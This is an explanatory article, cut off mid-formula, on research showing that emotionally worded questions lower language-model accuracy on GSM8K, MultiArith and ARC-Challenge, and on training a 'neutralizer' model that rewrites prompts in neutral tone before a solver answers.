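# Rewriting prompts into neutral language to recover model accuracy

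## What is a neutralizer, and why put one in front of a model?

A neutralizer is a language model trained to rewrite text in a neutral tone while keeping its content. Researchers have proposed placing one in front of a second language model, the solver, which answers questions. If a user types an angry or frightened question, the neutralizer rewrites it in a calm tone, and the solver receives only the rewritten version. This is meant to prevent errors that occur when a solver can answer a plainly worded question but gets it wrong when the wording expresses anger, fear or disgust.

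The neutralizer rewrites the question, and the solver, which is unchanged, answers the rewritten version. If f is the solver, g the neutralizer and x the question, the user gets f(g(x)) instead of f(x). Running a trained model on new input is called "inference", so g, which alters the input beforehand, is a pre-inference filter.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) ran the main test of the idea at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They rewrote school problems in six emotional tones, neutralized the rewrites, and gave every version to eighteen solvers, from models with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

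An emotional rewrite of this kind is a stylistic perturbation, a change in a question's wording that is meant to leave its correct answer unchanged, but sometimes the answer changes anyway. In one problem, Maddison has 5 boxes of 50 marbles and gets 20 more marbles from a friend, which makes 270. A sad rewrite described each of her boxes as "still empty". If a solver doesn't answer 270 to that version, we can't tell whether the sad tone affected it, because the facts changed too. Dokme and colleagues discarded the rewrite after a second language model flagged it, although human annotators had judged it equivalent. The rewrite lacked fidelity, the degree to which a new version keeps every number, relation and condition of the original. A neutralizer needs fidelity too, because it also rewrites the question and can lose information.

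### Elvis drives west, then east

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, illustrates the arrangement. Elvis leaves his house and drives west for 5 hours, then turns around and drives east for 8 hours, averaging 18 miles per hour both ways. How far is he from his house? He drives east for 8 − 5 = 3 hours longer than he drove west, so he ends up 3 × 18 = 54 miles from home.

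Dokme and colleagues gave this problem to Qwen-2.5-3B, a small solver with about three billion parameters, in four versions. With the original wording, it correctly answered 54. In the disgust version, Elvis drives for "a disgusting 5 hours", has to "slobber his way back east" for another 8, and manages "a measly 18mph". This version keeps the hours, directions and speed, but the solver answered 234, the total distance driven (13 × 18), because it added the two legs instead of subtracting one from the other.

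The neutralizer then received only the disgust version. It produced 35 plain words with the same hours, directions and speed, and the solver again answered 54. The wording shows which version the neutralizer worked from, because its "trip" matches the disgust version's "trips" rather than the original problem's "journey".

The fourth version is a paraphrase control, an unemotional rewording of similar length that tests whether rewording alone lowers accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, padded the original to 57 words, one more than the disgust version, with bland words such as "steadily" and "promptly". The solver answered 54 again, so length, at least, did not cause the mistake here.

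It is less clear that disgust caused the wrong answer. The original asks about "both parts" of one journey, while the disgust version mentions "both of these nauseating trips", which turns one journey into two and might lead a solver to add the distances. The neutral version restores "both parts", so the neutralizer removed the disgust and also fixed a slightly misleading phrase, and the example cannot separate the two effects. The disgust version still asks how far Elvis is from his house, so 234 is wrong on any fair reading. But this is one problem, chosen as an illustration and tested with one small solver, and benchmarks are needed to measure how often such errors happen.

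### Benchmarks, accuracy and the letters O, E and N

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a solver's accuracy is the percentage it gets right. For arithmetic, usually only the final number counts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, scored GSM8K by exact match with the reference answer. This method is easy and objective but a little crude, because a solver can get the point despite bad reasoning, or lose it through one mistake in otherwise sound reasoning.

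TEMPER draws on three benchmarks:

- GSM8K comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, written by people, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MultiArith is the name now in use for 600 worksheet problems that Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected to test programs on sums needing more than one operation, such as an addition followed by a subtraction.
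- ARC-Challenge is a set of 2,590 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, selected because two simple programs, one based on text search and one on which words tend to occur together, both got them wrong.

All three sets use the dry, impersonal prose of school exercises. This makes them convenient for studying tone, because the original text has so little of it. As Dokme and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes the contrast with an emotional rewrite larger than it would be for real messages from users.

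The dataset contains 900 original problems: 400 from GSM8K, 300 from MultiArith and 200 from ARC-Challenge. Each problem has six emotional rewrites, one each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Each emotional rewrite has a neutral version, made from that rewrite alone. O, E and N stand for the original, emotional and neutral versions, and also for a solver's accuracy on each. E and N are averages over the six emotions, so for GSM8K, O is based on 400 texts, and E and N on 2,400 each.

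The researchers gave the solvers two kinds of instruction. One simply asked for the answer, and the other used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the solver to reason step by step before it answers. In both cases, the researchers set the solvers to always choose the most probable next word fragment instead of sampling randomly. A different answer to the disgust version therefore comes from the different text, not from chance.

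The cost of emotional wording is O − E, which the study puts at roughly two to ten percentage points. There are two ways to express how much of it a neutralizer wins back, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data. One starts from the broken problems, those that the solver gets right in the original version and wrong in the emotional one. The recovery rate is the share of broken problems that the solver gets right again after neutralization. The other measure, net recovery, compares overall accuracy:

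net recovery = (N − E) / (O − E)

An invented example shows why the recovery rate and net recovery can differ. Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 original problems right. Emotional wording breaks 12 of those and, by luck, turns 2 wrong answers into right ones, so E is 80. Neutralization repairs 9 of the 12 broken problems, a recovery rate of 75 percent, but it also spoils 3 problems that the solver had answered correctly in both earlier versions. With the 2 lucky answers still right, N is 75 + 9 + 2 = 86, and net recovery is 6 / 10, or 60 percent. The recovery rate leaves out the 3 spoiled problems because emotional wording hadn't broken them, but they matter to someone deciding whether to install a filter.

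### Where the idea came from

Rewriting text in another tone is an established task in language processing, known as text style transfer. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) defines it as changing a text's style while preserving the content that does not depend on style. For example, a model might turn "Shut up! the video is starting!" into a polite request for quiet. But style and content are hard to separate cleanly. Researchers have long treated sentiment as a style and counted it a success to turn "The food is tasteless" into "The food is delicious", which reverses what the reviewer claims. Mukherjee and Dušek also note that, in automatic scoring, outputs that match the target style better tend to preserve less of the content. Some loss may be tolerable in a restaurant review, but dropping the word "each" from an arithmetic problem may change the answer.

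The word "neutralizing" came into this literature through Wikipedia, whose editors have a policy of writing from a neutral point of view. The site's public edit history shows sentences before and after correction. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) gathered about 180,000 such pairs from edits made between 2004 and 2019 and trained models to make similar corrections. In their best-known example, a headline has a politician "exposed" as unprincipled, and the model changes the verb to "described", so that the headline reports the charge without implying that it is true.

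That work aimed to make prose fairer for human readers, not to prepare input for a second model. The neutral edit also deliberately weakens the original claim. Another pair in the collection changes "the deepest game" to "one of the deepest games", which is good editing for an encyclopedia. In a word problem, changing "the tallest" to "one of the tallest" could leave the question without a unique answer. A neutralizer for a solver has to remove the emotion without changing any claims, which is a narrower job than that of Wikipedia's editors.

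Larry Heck's group at Georgia Tech took the step from human readers to machine readers, starting with sarcasm on the web. Many question-answering systems use retrieval, searching a collection of documents and giving the best passages to a language model along with the user's question. Research systems mostly search Wikipedia, but commercial ones search the open internet, where some text is sarcastic. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues (2024) observed that models can detect sarcasm when asked to, yet often take it literally when they use a passage to answer a question. They rewrote Wikipedia passages sarcastically, keeping the facts accurate in some and distorting them in others. They then tried two remedies that left the sarcastic text in place: instructing the model to attend to the text's connotations, and using a small classifier to label each passage as sarcastic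 or not.

In *Reading with Intent*, a follow-up under nearly the same title, the group then trained an "emotion-translator" that converts passages between tones (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025). They used it to make the sarcastic passages neutral before passing them to an unchanged model, which helped when those passages were factually accurate. This setup is already f(g(x)), except that the filter rewrote only the retrieved passages and left the user's question as written.

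TEMPER (2026) applied the filter to the question instead. Heck and Reichman were again among the researchers, and the new translator can add emotion to a plain problem or remove it from an emotional one. Dokme and colleagues first used neutralization to check whether the emotional rewrites had preserved the information needed to solve the problems. If a rewrite had dropped a number, for instance, a neutralizer that never saw the original should have had no way to restore it. A solver's success on the neutral version is therefore evidence that the information was still in the emotional one. The researchers then suggest that the same tool could run before a solver in ordinary use, as a "lightweight" defence. This extrapolates from the experiment, because a machine wrote TEMPER's emotional questions, and they leave real users' messages to future work.

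### What makes a filter attractive

A developer who wants a solver to handle angry questions better could retrain it. That requires access to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which many companies keep private. Five of the eighteen solvers in TEMPER, including GPT-5 and o3, are OpenAI models with private weights, which customers use by sending text and getting text back. A neutralizer needs only this kind of access, so anyone who controls the text on its way to the solver can install one without the cooperation or knowledge of the solver's maker.

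One filter can also work with many solvers. In 2025, Reichman and colleagues used a single translator to prepare passages for four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In TEMPER, all eighteen solvers received the same neutralized problems, produced by versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than several of the solvers. Retraining would have meant training each solver separately, and doing so again whenever a new model replaced an old one. A filter can stay in place when the solver changes, though its benefit may vary from solver to solver.

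A neutralizer's output is also easy to check because it is ordinary text. A person can compare it with the user's message, and a short program can check that every number in one appears in the other. Retraining produces no intermediate text to check, so if a retrained solver starts to mishandle some kind of question, the cause is somewhere in its weights.

However, every question passes through two models, which adds computation and delay even when the user was already calm. The solver also sees only the rewritten text, so if the neutralizer drops a condition, the solver can't check the original message for it.

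## How much accuracy does emotional wording cost?

In TEMPER, emotional wording lowered the average GSM8K accuracy of twelve open-source solvers from 78.6 to 73.5 percent, a loss of 5.1 percentage points. The same solvers lost 2.9 points on MultiArith and 6.2 on ARC-Challenge. In those runs, the solvers were simply asked for an answer. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the losses only somewhat, to 4.2, 2.2 and 4.2 points respectively.

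The twelve have between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Dokme and colleagues put the other six solvers in a "frontier" group: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3. These lost about 2 points on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and about 1 on MultiArith. The table shows average accuracy in percent without chain-of-thought prompting, with the paraphrase control, the unemotional rewording, in the last column.

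| Benchmark | Solvers | Original | Emotional | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 open-source | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K | 6 frontier | 96.5 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
| MultiArith | 12 open-source | 86.6 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| MultiArith | 6 frontier | 98.6 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 open-source | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6 frontier | 96.3 | 94.2 | 96.9 |

Frontier solvers lost fewer percentage points of accuracy than open-source solvers, but their error rate rose more in relative terms. Emotional wording raised the frontier solvers' error rate on GSM8K from 3.5 to 5.8 percent, an increase of about two-thirds. The open-source solvers' error rate rose from 21.4 to 26.5 percent, an increase of about a quarter.

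Some individual results fall outside TEMPER's range of 2 to 10 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11 points on MultiArith (from 94 to 83 percent), while GPT-5.4 lost 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy fell in 105 of the 108 comparisons, which covered 18 solvers, three benchmarks and two instructions. The three exceptions all came from small solvers, which did slightly better on the emotional versions of MultiArith.

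The loss also varies by emotion. Averaged over all eighteen solvers and the three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 6.4 points for disgust, 5.2 for fear, 4.1 for sadness, 2.6 for anger, 2.4 for surprise and 1.9 for joy. The drop reached 9.8 points for disgust on ARC-Challenge but was only 0.1 for joy on MultiArith. Anger is therefore one of the milder cases, although angry users are the obvious use case for a neutralizer. This may be partly because the anger in these rewrites is faint. Human raters recognized it in 11 of 20 anger rewrites, compared with 17 of 18 for disgust.

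### Which losses could be chance?

The solvers did not sample at random, so the only randomness in the measured loss came from the choice of problems. Another 400 problems from GSM8K might have shown a larger or smaller loss. Dokme and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They calculated the loss on 10,000 random draws of 400 problems from the original 400, allowing repeats within each draw, and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, the loss was 8.7 points, with a confidence interval of 5.5 to 11.8.

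They also used McNemar's test, which looks only at problems where the solver's two answers differ in correctness. If emotional wording breaks a problems and by luck fixes b others, the test asks whether a exceeds b by more than chance would produce:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

If 30 problems break and 10 get fixed, χ² is 400 / 40 = 10, which is much larger than chance usually produces. If 22 break and 18 get fixed, χ² is 0.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

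With chain-of-thought prompting, thirteen of the fourteen solvers in the published table of tests had significant accuracy losses on both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, got only a third of the original GSM8K problems right, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On MultiArith, where most solvers score close to 100 percent, only five of the fourteen losses were significant.

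GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 are missing from that table. Dokme and colleagues report that these models lost roughly 1 to 3 points and that the losses were not statistically significant. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, because a solver that is right more than 94 percent of the time leaves few problems in which a change can show up. This explanation fits their numbers poorly. With chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, GPT-5 lost 3.0 points from a starting accuracy of 97.5 percent, which they report as not significant, while DeepSeek-V3's smaller loss of 2.0 points from 95.8 percent on the same 400 problems is reported as significant. Without intervals for the four OpenAI models, the difference is hard to interpret.

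All four solvers did worse with emotional wording on all three benchmarks and with both instructions, so accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the solvers all read the same rewrites, and a few badly written ones could lower every score.

### How strong was the emotion?

For each problem and emotion, the dataset gives the solvers the most heavily transformed rewrite that preserved the mathematics, rather than a typical one. Dokme and colleagues trained five versions of their translator and had each rewrite every problem. They discarded rewrites that changed the mathematics and, from the rest, kept the one with the lowest BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

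This choice probably inflated the loss only a little, because the surviving candidates' BERTScores were within 1 to 3 percent of one another. Rewrites from another source support this. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 directly for emotional versions of the same 900 problems and tested them on four solvers. GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.1 points, compared with roughly 3.0 to 3.5 points for the trained translators' versions. MultiArith accuracy fell by 2.0 points with the DeepSeek-V3 versions.

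On ARC-Challenge, however, DeepSeek-V3's versions did not lower accuracy. Dokme and colleagues attribute this to the model adding too little emotion to multiple-choice questions. That may be right, but the main dataset shows its largest loss on ARC-Challenge, and the result there depends on who rewrites the questions. Translators built on two other models, Qwen and Mistral, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 to 4.6 points across the three benchmarks.

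If emotion is the cause, stronger emotion should do more harm. The researchers trained further versions of the translator to write more intensely and removed the rewrites that two other language models judged unfaithful. On the remaining texts, four solvers lost an average of 2.8 points at the normal setting and 17.5 at a much stronger one. But the share of unfaithful rewrites also rose, from about 1 percent to 39 percent. A filter that has to catch that many will miss some, so part of the 17.5-point loss may come from problems whose answers had changed.

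In the main dataset, failures rise only modestly as the emotion gets stronger. Dokme and colleagues sorted the emotional versions into ten groups by how confidently a classifier, a program that labels the emotion in a text, detected the intended emotion. Of the problems they had answered correctly in the original wording, solvers failed 7.1 percent in the group with the weakest emotion and 10.1 percent in the group with the strongest. Most of the failures would therefore have happened at any intensity on this scale. Some would follow from almost any rewording, which turns a few right answers wrong and a few wrong answers right. The scale is also imperfect, because a classifier that mislabels an angry text as disgusted gives it a low score for anger, however emotional it is.

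### Is it the emotion or the rewording?

An emotional rewrite changes the words, usually makes the problem longer, and gives it an unusual style. Any of these might confuse a solver. The paraphrase control accounts for the first two. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each problem with bland filler, following ten rules. These included keeping every number, unit and relation, avoiding emotional language, and aiming for the average length of the problem's six emotional versions.

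Paraphrasing changed accuracy by a little over 1 point on average across all solvers, benchmarks and instructions, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. On GSM8K, the open-source solvers lost 1.3 points with the paraphrases, compared with 5.1 with emotional wording. Dokme and colleagues conclude that the emotional content causes the loss, not the rewording itself.

Their figures support this less well for the larger solvers on arithmetic. For the four largest open-source solvers, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters, plain paraphrases lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 2.3 points without chain-of-thought prompting, and emotional wording lowered it by 3.0. With chain-of-thought prompting, the losses were 2.6 and about 3.5 points. Plain rewording could therefore account for about three-quarters of these solvers' GSM8K loss. Qwen-2.5-72B even did worse on the paraphrases,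 at 93.5 percent, than on the emotional versions, at 93.9. The frontier solvers also did no better on paraphrases than on emotional versions of MultiArith, scoring 97.5 percent on both.

Other results support Dokme and colleagues' claim. On ARC-Challenge, the same four large solvers lost 1.4 points to paraphrases and 4.8 to emotional wording. The frontier solvers lost nothing to paraphrases on GSM8K, which also suggests that the paraphrases were sound. All of these differences involve small numbers of problems, since one point on MultiArith is three problems out of 300. The evidence that emotion has an effect separate from paraphrasing is good for small solvers and for the science questions, but weak for strong solvers doing arithmetic.

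The paraphrases missed their target length on one benchmark, MultiArith, where emotional versions averaged 1.53 times the length of the original problems. Paraphrases averaged no more than 1.19 times the original length on any benchmark. Dokme and colleagues therefore compared emotional versions and paraphrases that had grown by similar proportions. Among those 10 to 20 percent longer than the original, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for emotional versions and 0.3 points for paraphrases. They also collected 1,675 cases in which one of four solvers got the original problem right but the emotional version wrong. In 286 of these, the emotional version was no longer than the original, so added length can't have caused the error.

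That leaves style. The researchers had all 900 problems rewritten in three more ways and tested them on two solvers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

- Archaic versions used Shakespearean vocabulary and verb forms, and caused no loss.
- Bureaucratic versions used legalistic sentences full of sub-clauses. Accuracy rose by about 0.3 points.
- "Gross but neutral" versions added decay and grime in a flat voice, without any emotion words. They cost about 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3 or so that emotional versions cost.

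These results show that a strange style isn't enough to lower accuracy. The archaic versions were about as hard to predict, word by word, as the emotional ones, but they did not lower accuracy. Neither did the bureaucratic versions, which sounded the least natural of all. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 whether a real person might send such a text to an AI assistant, and the bureaucratic versions averaged 1.02.

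The gross versions lowered accuracy as much as the emotional ones, even though they contain only unpleasant things and no angry or frightened narrator. Dokme and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from "affectively loaded content", meaning material that tends to arouse feeling, whether or not anyone in the text expresses any. The drop could also have a simpler cause, since the gross versions add new objects and images to the problem, while archaic grammar and bland filler do not. A version with vivid but harmless details, such as the colour of the marbles or the weather on the day of the drive, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the controls don't include one. Only two solvers were tested, both small, so the style results are suggestive at best for larger models.

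Emotional wording lowers accuracy even when absurd texts that nobody would write are excluded. Among emotional versions rated 2 to 5 on the same naturalness scale, the loss stayed between 2.2 and 2.6 points. It was highest, at 5.2 points, among those with the lowest rating, but these made up only 4 percent of the evaluations. About 2.5 points is therefore a fair estimate of the loss for the most believable messages in the dataset.

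### Did the rewrites keep the problems the same?

All of this assumes that the emotional versions have the same answers as the originals. Some of the failures Dokme and colleagues print as examples make that doubtful.

One GSM8K problem describes children in a drill who "stand 8 in a row", with 7 rows "each for 5 different Schools". The answer is 8 × 7 × 5 = 280. In the fearful version, which the researchers print in shortened form, the 7 rows are "divided among 5 different Schools". Llama-3.1-8B answered 56. The researchers say it skipped a step because the fearful language obscured one of the factors. But 7 rows of 8 children divided among five schools make 56 children in total, so the model's answer is correct for the wording as printed.

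In a second problem, a company divides its employees into 3 groups of 200 for a tour and assigns 7 guides to each group, so 3 × 207 = 621 people go on the tour. In the fearful version, the guides watch "from the shadows", and the question asks for "the total number of people trapped on this tour". A careful reader could decide that the guides aren't trapped and answer 600.

In the third case, which may be the clearest, Emily scores 16 points in the first round of a game and 33 in the second, then loses 48, so she ends with 1. In the sad version, she starts with 16 points, "followed by a brief surge to 33 points". This most naturally means that her total is now 33, in which case she ends with −15. The word "to" has changed the sum, but an automatic check for missing numbers would pass the text because all the numbers are still there.

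To address this kind of worry, the researchers audited all 2,400 emotional versions of the GSM8K problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened them, GPT-4o ruled on disputed cases, and the researchers examined the flagged texts by hand. They found 3 errors (0.12 percent) and considered all three borderline. The same procedure found 17 errors in DeepSeek-V3's direct rewrites. Typical errors changed an eighth to a half, or "7 more than" to "twice plus 7".

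If the rate is 0.12 percent, unfaithful rewrites explain almost none of the loss. But that figure may be too low, because the audit covered only one of the three benchmarks, and a person checked only the texts that a language model had flagged first. The problem about the drill is from GSM8K, so either it is one of the three errors or the audit missed it. An audit for changed facts may also miss a sentence that has only become ambiguous, like the one about the guides in the shadows.

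The frontier solvers provide an independent check on how much of the loss comes from faulty rewrites. A rewrite that changes the answer should make a strong solver fail as surely as a weak one. GPT-5.4 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, or about 29 of the 2,400 versions. If 5 percent of the versions had been broken, it should have lost far more. Faulty rewrites can therefore explain perhaps one point of the 5.1 that the open-source solvers lost, and the rest looks like a real loss of accuracy. This check could miss some faulty rewrites because GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a solver that saw a problem in training may give the original answer even when the new wording calls for a different one.

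For the frontier solvers, the whole loss is 1 or 2 points, so an error rate of 1 or 2 percent in the texts is enough to produce all of it. Whether emotion itself still affects these models on arithmetic therefore depends on the few doubtful texts that the audit is least able to count.

### Emotion beside the question and inside it

Most other researchers have added emotional text next to the question without rewording it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, had GPT-4o write emotional sentences of five to eight words, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They placed one before each question and changed nothing else. On GSM8K, no emotion changed accuracy by as much as half a point for three of the four models tested, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. GPT-OSS lost up to 1.8 points, with anger causing the largest drop. Moving the sentence to the middle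 or the end made little difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tested stronger wording on medical exam questions, and accuracy fell only slightly from "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Emotional sentences written by graduate students had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Accuracy changed clearly more only on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions, where it rose or fell depending on the solver.

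They also tried emotional paraphrases of the GSM8K problems, which is close to what TEMPER does, and accuracy dropped for every solver and every emotion, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The next table compares the average loss across the four solvers with the average across all eighteen in TEMPER, also on GSM8K.

| Emotion | Zhao and colleagues, paraphrased | Dokme and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3.3 | 6.1 |
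| Disgust | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Sadness | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Anger | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Joy | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Surprise | 7.4 | 2.5 |

The two columns rank five of the emotions in nearly the same order, although they come from separate groups that used different rewrites. Fear, disgust and sadness lower accuracy the most, and anger and joy lower it less. Lower figures are to be expected in the first column because its four solvers all start at about 95 percent accuracy, while TEMPER includes much weaker ones.

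The exception is surprise, which lowered accuracy by far the most for all four solvers tested by Zhao and colleagues but was one of the mildest emotions in TEMPER. Putting a surprised sentence before the question had almost no effect, so something in the surprised paraphrases must be responsible. A likely cause is that they altered the problems, but readers can't tell because Zhao and colleagues describe no check that the paraphrases preserved the facts. They attribute the losses to the rephrasing, which they think makes the text less like what the solver saw in training. Without an unemotional paraphrase for comparison, they can't separate that effect from the effect of emotion. TEMPER's controls were designed to separate the two, so it is the better guide where the papers disagree about the cause.

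The two studies suggest that emotional wording reduces accuracy only a little when it has its own sentence, and more when it is mixed in with the facts. This makes sense for arithmetic, because a solver can safely ignore "I feel like crying over this mess" but not "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours", which includes a number it needs. The finding also narrows the use of a neutralizer, since a user who complains and then pastes in a textbook problem probably doesn't need one.

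The effect of adding an emotional sentence to a question may depend on the model answering it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested questions from several benchmarks with a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after them. Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive to the tone than a model of similar size distilled from (trained on the output of) DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

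### Rudeness, threats and stray words

Some experiments with added text have found much larger effects. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put polite, rude, flattering or threatening sentences before 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 82.4 to 71.2 percent under threats, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's fell from 70.9 to 60.5 percent when flattered. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 89.4 to 90.7 percent under threats, and GPT-4o lost only 2 points.

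Two features of this experiment limit what we can conclude from it about TEMPER. Dobariya and Kumar told the solvers to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so any reasoning had to happen outside the visible reply. Their significance tests also compare ten runs over the same questions, so they can establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gets seven or eight more of these 570 questions right, but not that it would improve on others. In 2025 they reported that very rude prompts beat very polite ones by 4 points on GPT-4o over 50 questions, but in the new runs on 50 questions the gap was 0.4 points.

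Politeness also had weak effects in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), in which Cai and colleagues tested prompts ranging from very polite to very rude on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral and very polite prompts tended to do better than very rude ones, but the only significant differences were in a few humanities subjects, such as philosophy and professional law.

A more troubling result for the emotional explanation comes from Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*. They appended a single word to each of 900 questions and allowed the solver to reply with one token, a word or fragment of a word. The word was polite, insulting, obscene or simply out of place, such as "banana". Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 59 to 47 percent after an obscenity, which looks like a strong effect of hostility until one sees that random words took it down to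 46. GPT-5-nano, too, lost more to random words than to obscenities, 4.4 points against 2.7. (The paper gives these changes as percentages of the starting accuracy, so the drop of 12 points for Gemini appears there as 20.5 percent.)

Most of this loss disappeared once solvers could answer freely. GPT-5-nano lost about 1 point after obscenities and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 2. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was unaffected even when restricted to one token. A solver under that restriction has no room to work around a distraction, and a stray word at the end of the prompt sits where the answer should begin. So Shimgekar and colleagues have shown mainly that one-token answering is fragile. But their random words are a useful control, and they suggest that the loss comes from distraction in general rather than hostility.

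### Tests on newer models

The newest solver in TEMPER is GPT-5.4. Two later experiments include more recent or comparably strong models, though neither uses TEMPER's rewrites.

In *Sticks and Stones* (ICML 2026), Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models and four reasoning benchmarks. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand and gave every model the same questions with positive, negative and neutral framings. Accuracy under positive and negative framings differed by only 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.42. If praise or threats lowered accuracy by several points, as earlier work had claimed, a test of this size would have detected it.

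Both kinds of framing scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral framing's 88.9 percent. This drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing several hypotheses, and it is close to what the frontier solvers lost in TEMPER. Joshi and colleagues then added a distracting text without emotion, and the result led them to favour distraction by irrelevant material as the explanation. They planned this comparison only after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Still, it agrees with Shimgekar and colleagues' result for random words. But distraction does not obviously explain TEMPER's finding that disgust does more than three times the harm of joy, unless disgusting details are more distracting.

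The other experiment used speech. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested eight models that take audio directly. A language model rewrote questions in frustrated wording, and a speech program read each version aloud in both a calm and a frustrated voice. The 353 tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. Frustrated wording in a calm voice changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +2.6 points, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the change was −0.6 points.

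When asked about the speaker's tone, the models called it frustrated in 40 to 75 percent of the recordings with frustrated wording, so failing to notice the frustration doesn't fully explain why their accuracy held up. Unlike TEMPER's translators, the rewriting model was told to sound impatient, as if the user doubted that the assistant would take care, and to add no insults or new facts. The resulting emotion was mild and mostly directed at the assistant.

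Luo and colleagues gave explicit instructions to keep every number, option and condition, but 47 of their first 400 frustrated versions (nearly 12 percent) failed a check for missing information. In some, for instance, an answer option had vanished or the text referred to "the same options as before". They dropped all 47. If the unchecked paraphrases of Zhao and colleagues had faults at even half that rate, those faults would explain most of their accuracy losses without any effect from emotional wording.

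With those faults removed, the frustrated wording did not detectably reduce accuracy, but 353 tasks are too few to settle whether it does. The one clear effect in the experiment, a gain of 7.7 points for one model when the voice was frustrated, has a confidence interval from 3.0 to 12.2. With estimates this imprecise, the experiment could easily miss a loss of 2.6 points, the average that TEMPER found for anger, the closest of its emotions to frustration.

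## How is a neutralizer trained?

The neutralizer in TEMPER is the same translator that made the problems emotional, but with a different instruction. Dokme and colleagues trained it on pairs of texts with the same content, one neutral and one emotional.

### The training pairs

Arithmetic problems don't come in both neutral and emotional versions, so the researchers had to create the pairs. They took 10,000 problems from three existing collections (AQuA-RAT, MathQA and ASDiv) and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one in the six emotions, which produced 60,000 pairs. They instructed the model to keep all numbers and mathematical words, leave the question at the end, and not solve the problem.

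The translator trained on every pair in both directions, from the neutral problem to the emotional version and back. Another 6,000 pairs had the same text on both sides, which brought the total to 126,000.

In the neutralizing direction, the target output is always the original problem, not text written by DeepSeek-V3, so the neutralizer learns to write the plain prose of school exercises. It was later tested on GSM8K problems, which were not in its training data but are the same kind of text. An angry message about a phone contract would be much less like the text it was trained on.

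Some of the training pairs are probably faulty. DeepSeek-V3's direct rewrites of GSM8K came from the same prompt, and if the training pairs have the error rate the audit found in those rewrites, about 425 of the 60,000 are wrong. If an emotional version says "half" where the original says "an eighth", the pair trains the neutralizer to change "half" to "an eighth". These errors probably do little damage because they would affect fewer than one pair in a hundred.

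### Fine-tuning and the loss

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that can already follow instructions, by continuing its training on their own pairs. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by leaving the model's existing weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights added to them. One pass through the pairs took about eight hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip, and each translator needed two passes. Training the five versions of the translator that produced the dataset therefore took about 80 hours, not counting the time for DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 rewrites.

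Training adjusts the extra weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_CE + λ · L_aux

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts the target text. The model receives the input x and the correct target text up to some point, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If the target consists of the fragments y₁ to y_N, then

L_CE = −Σ log p(y_j | y₁, …, y_{j−1}, x)

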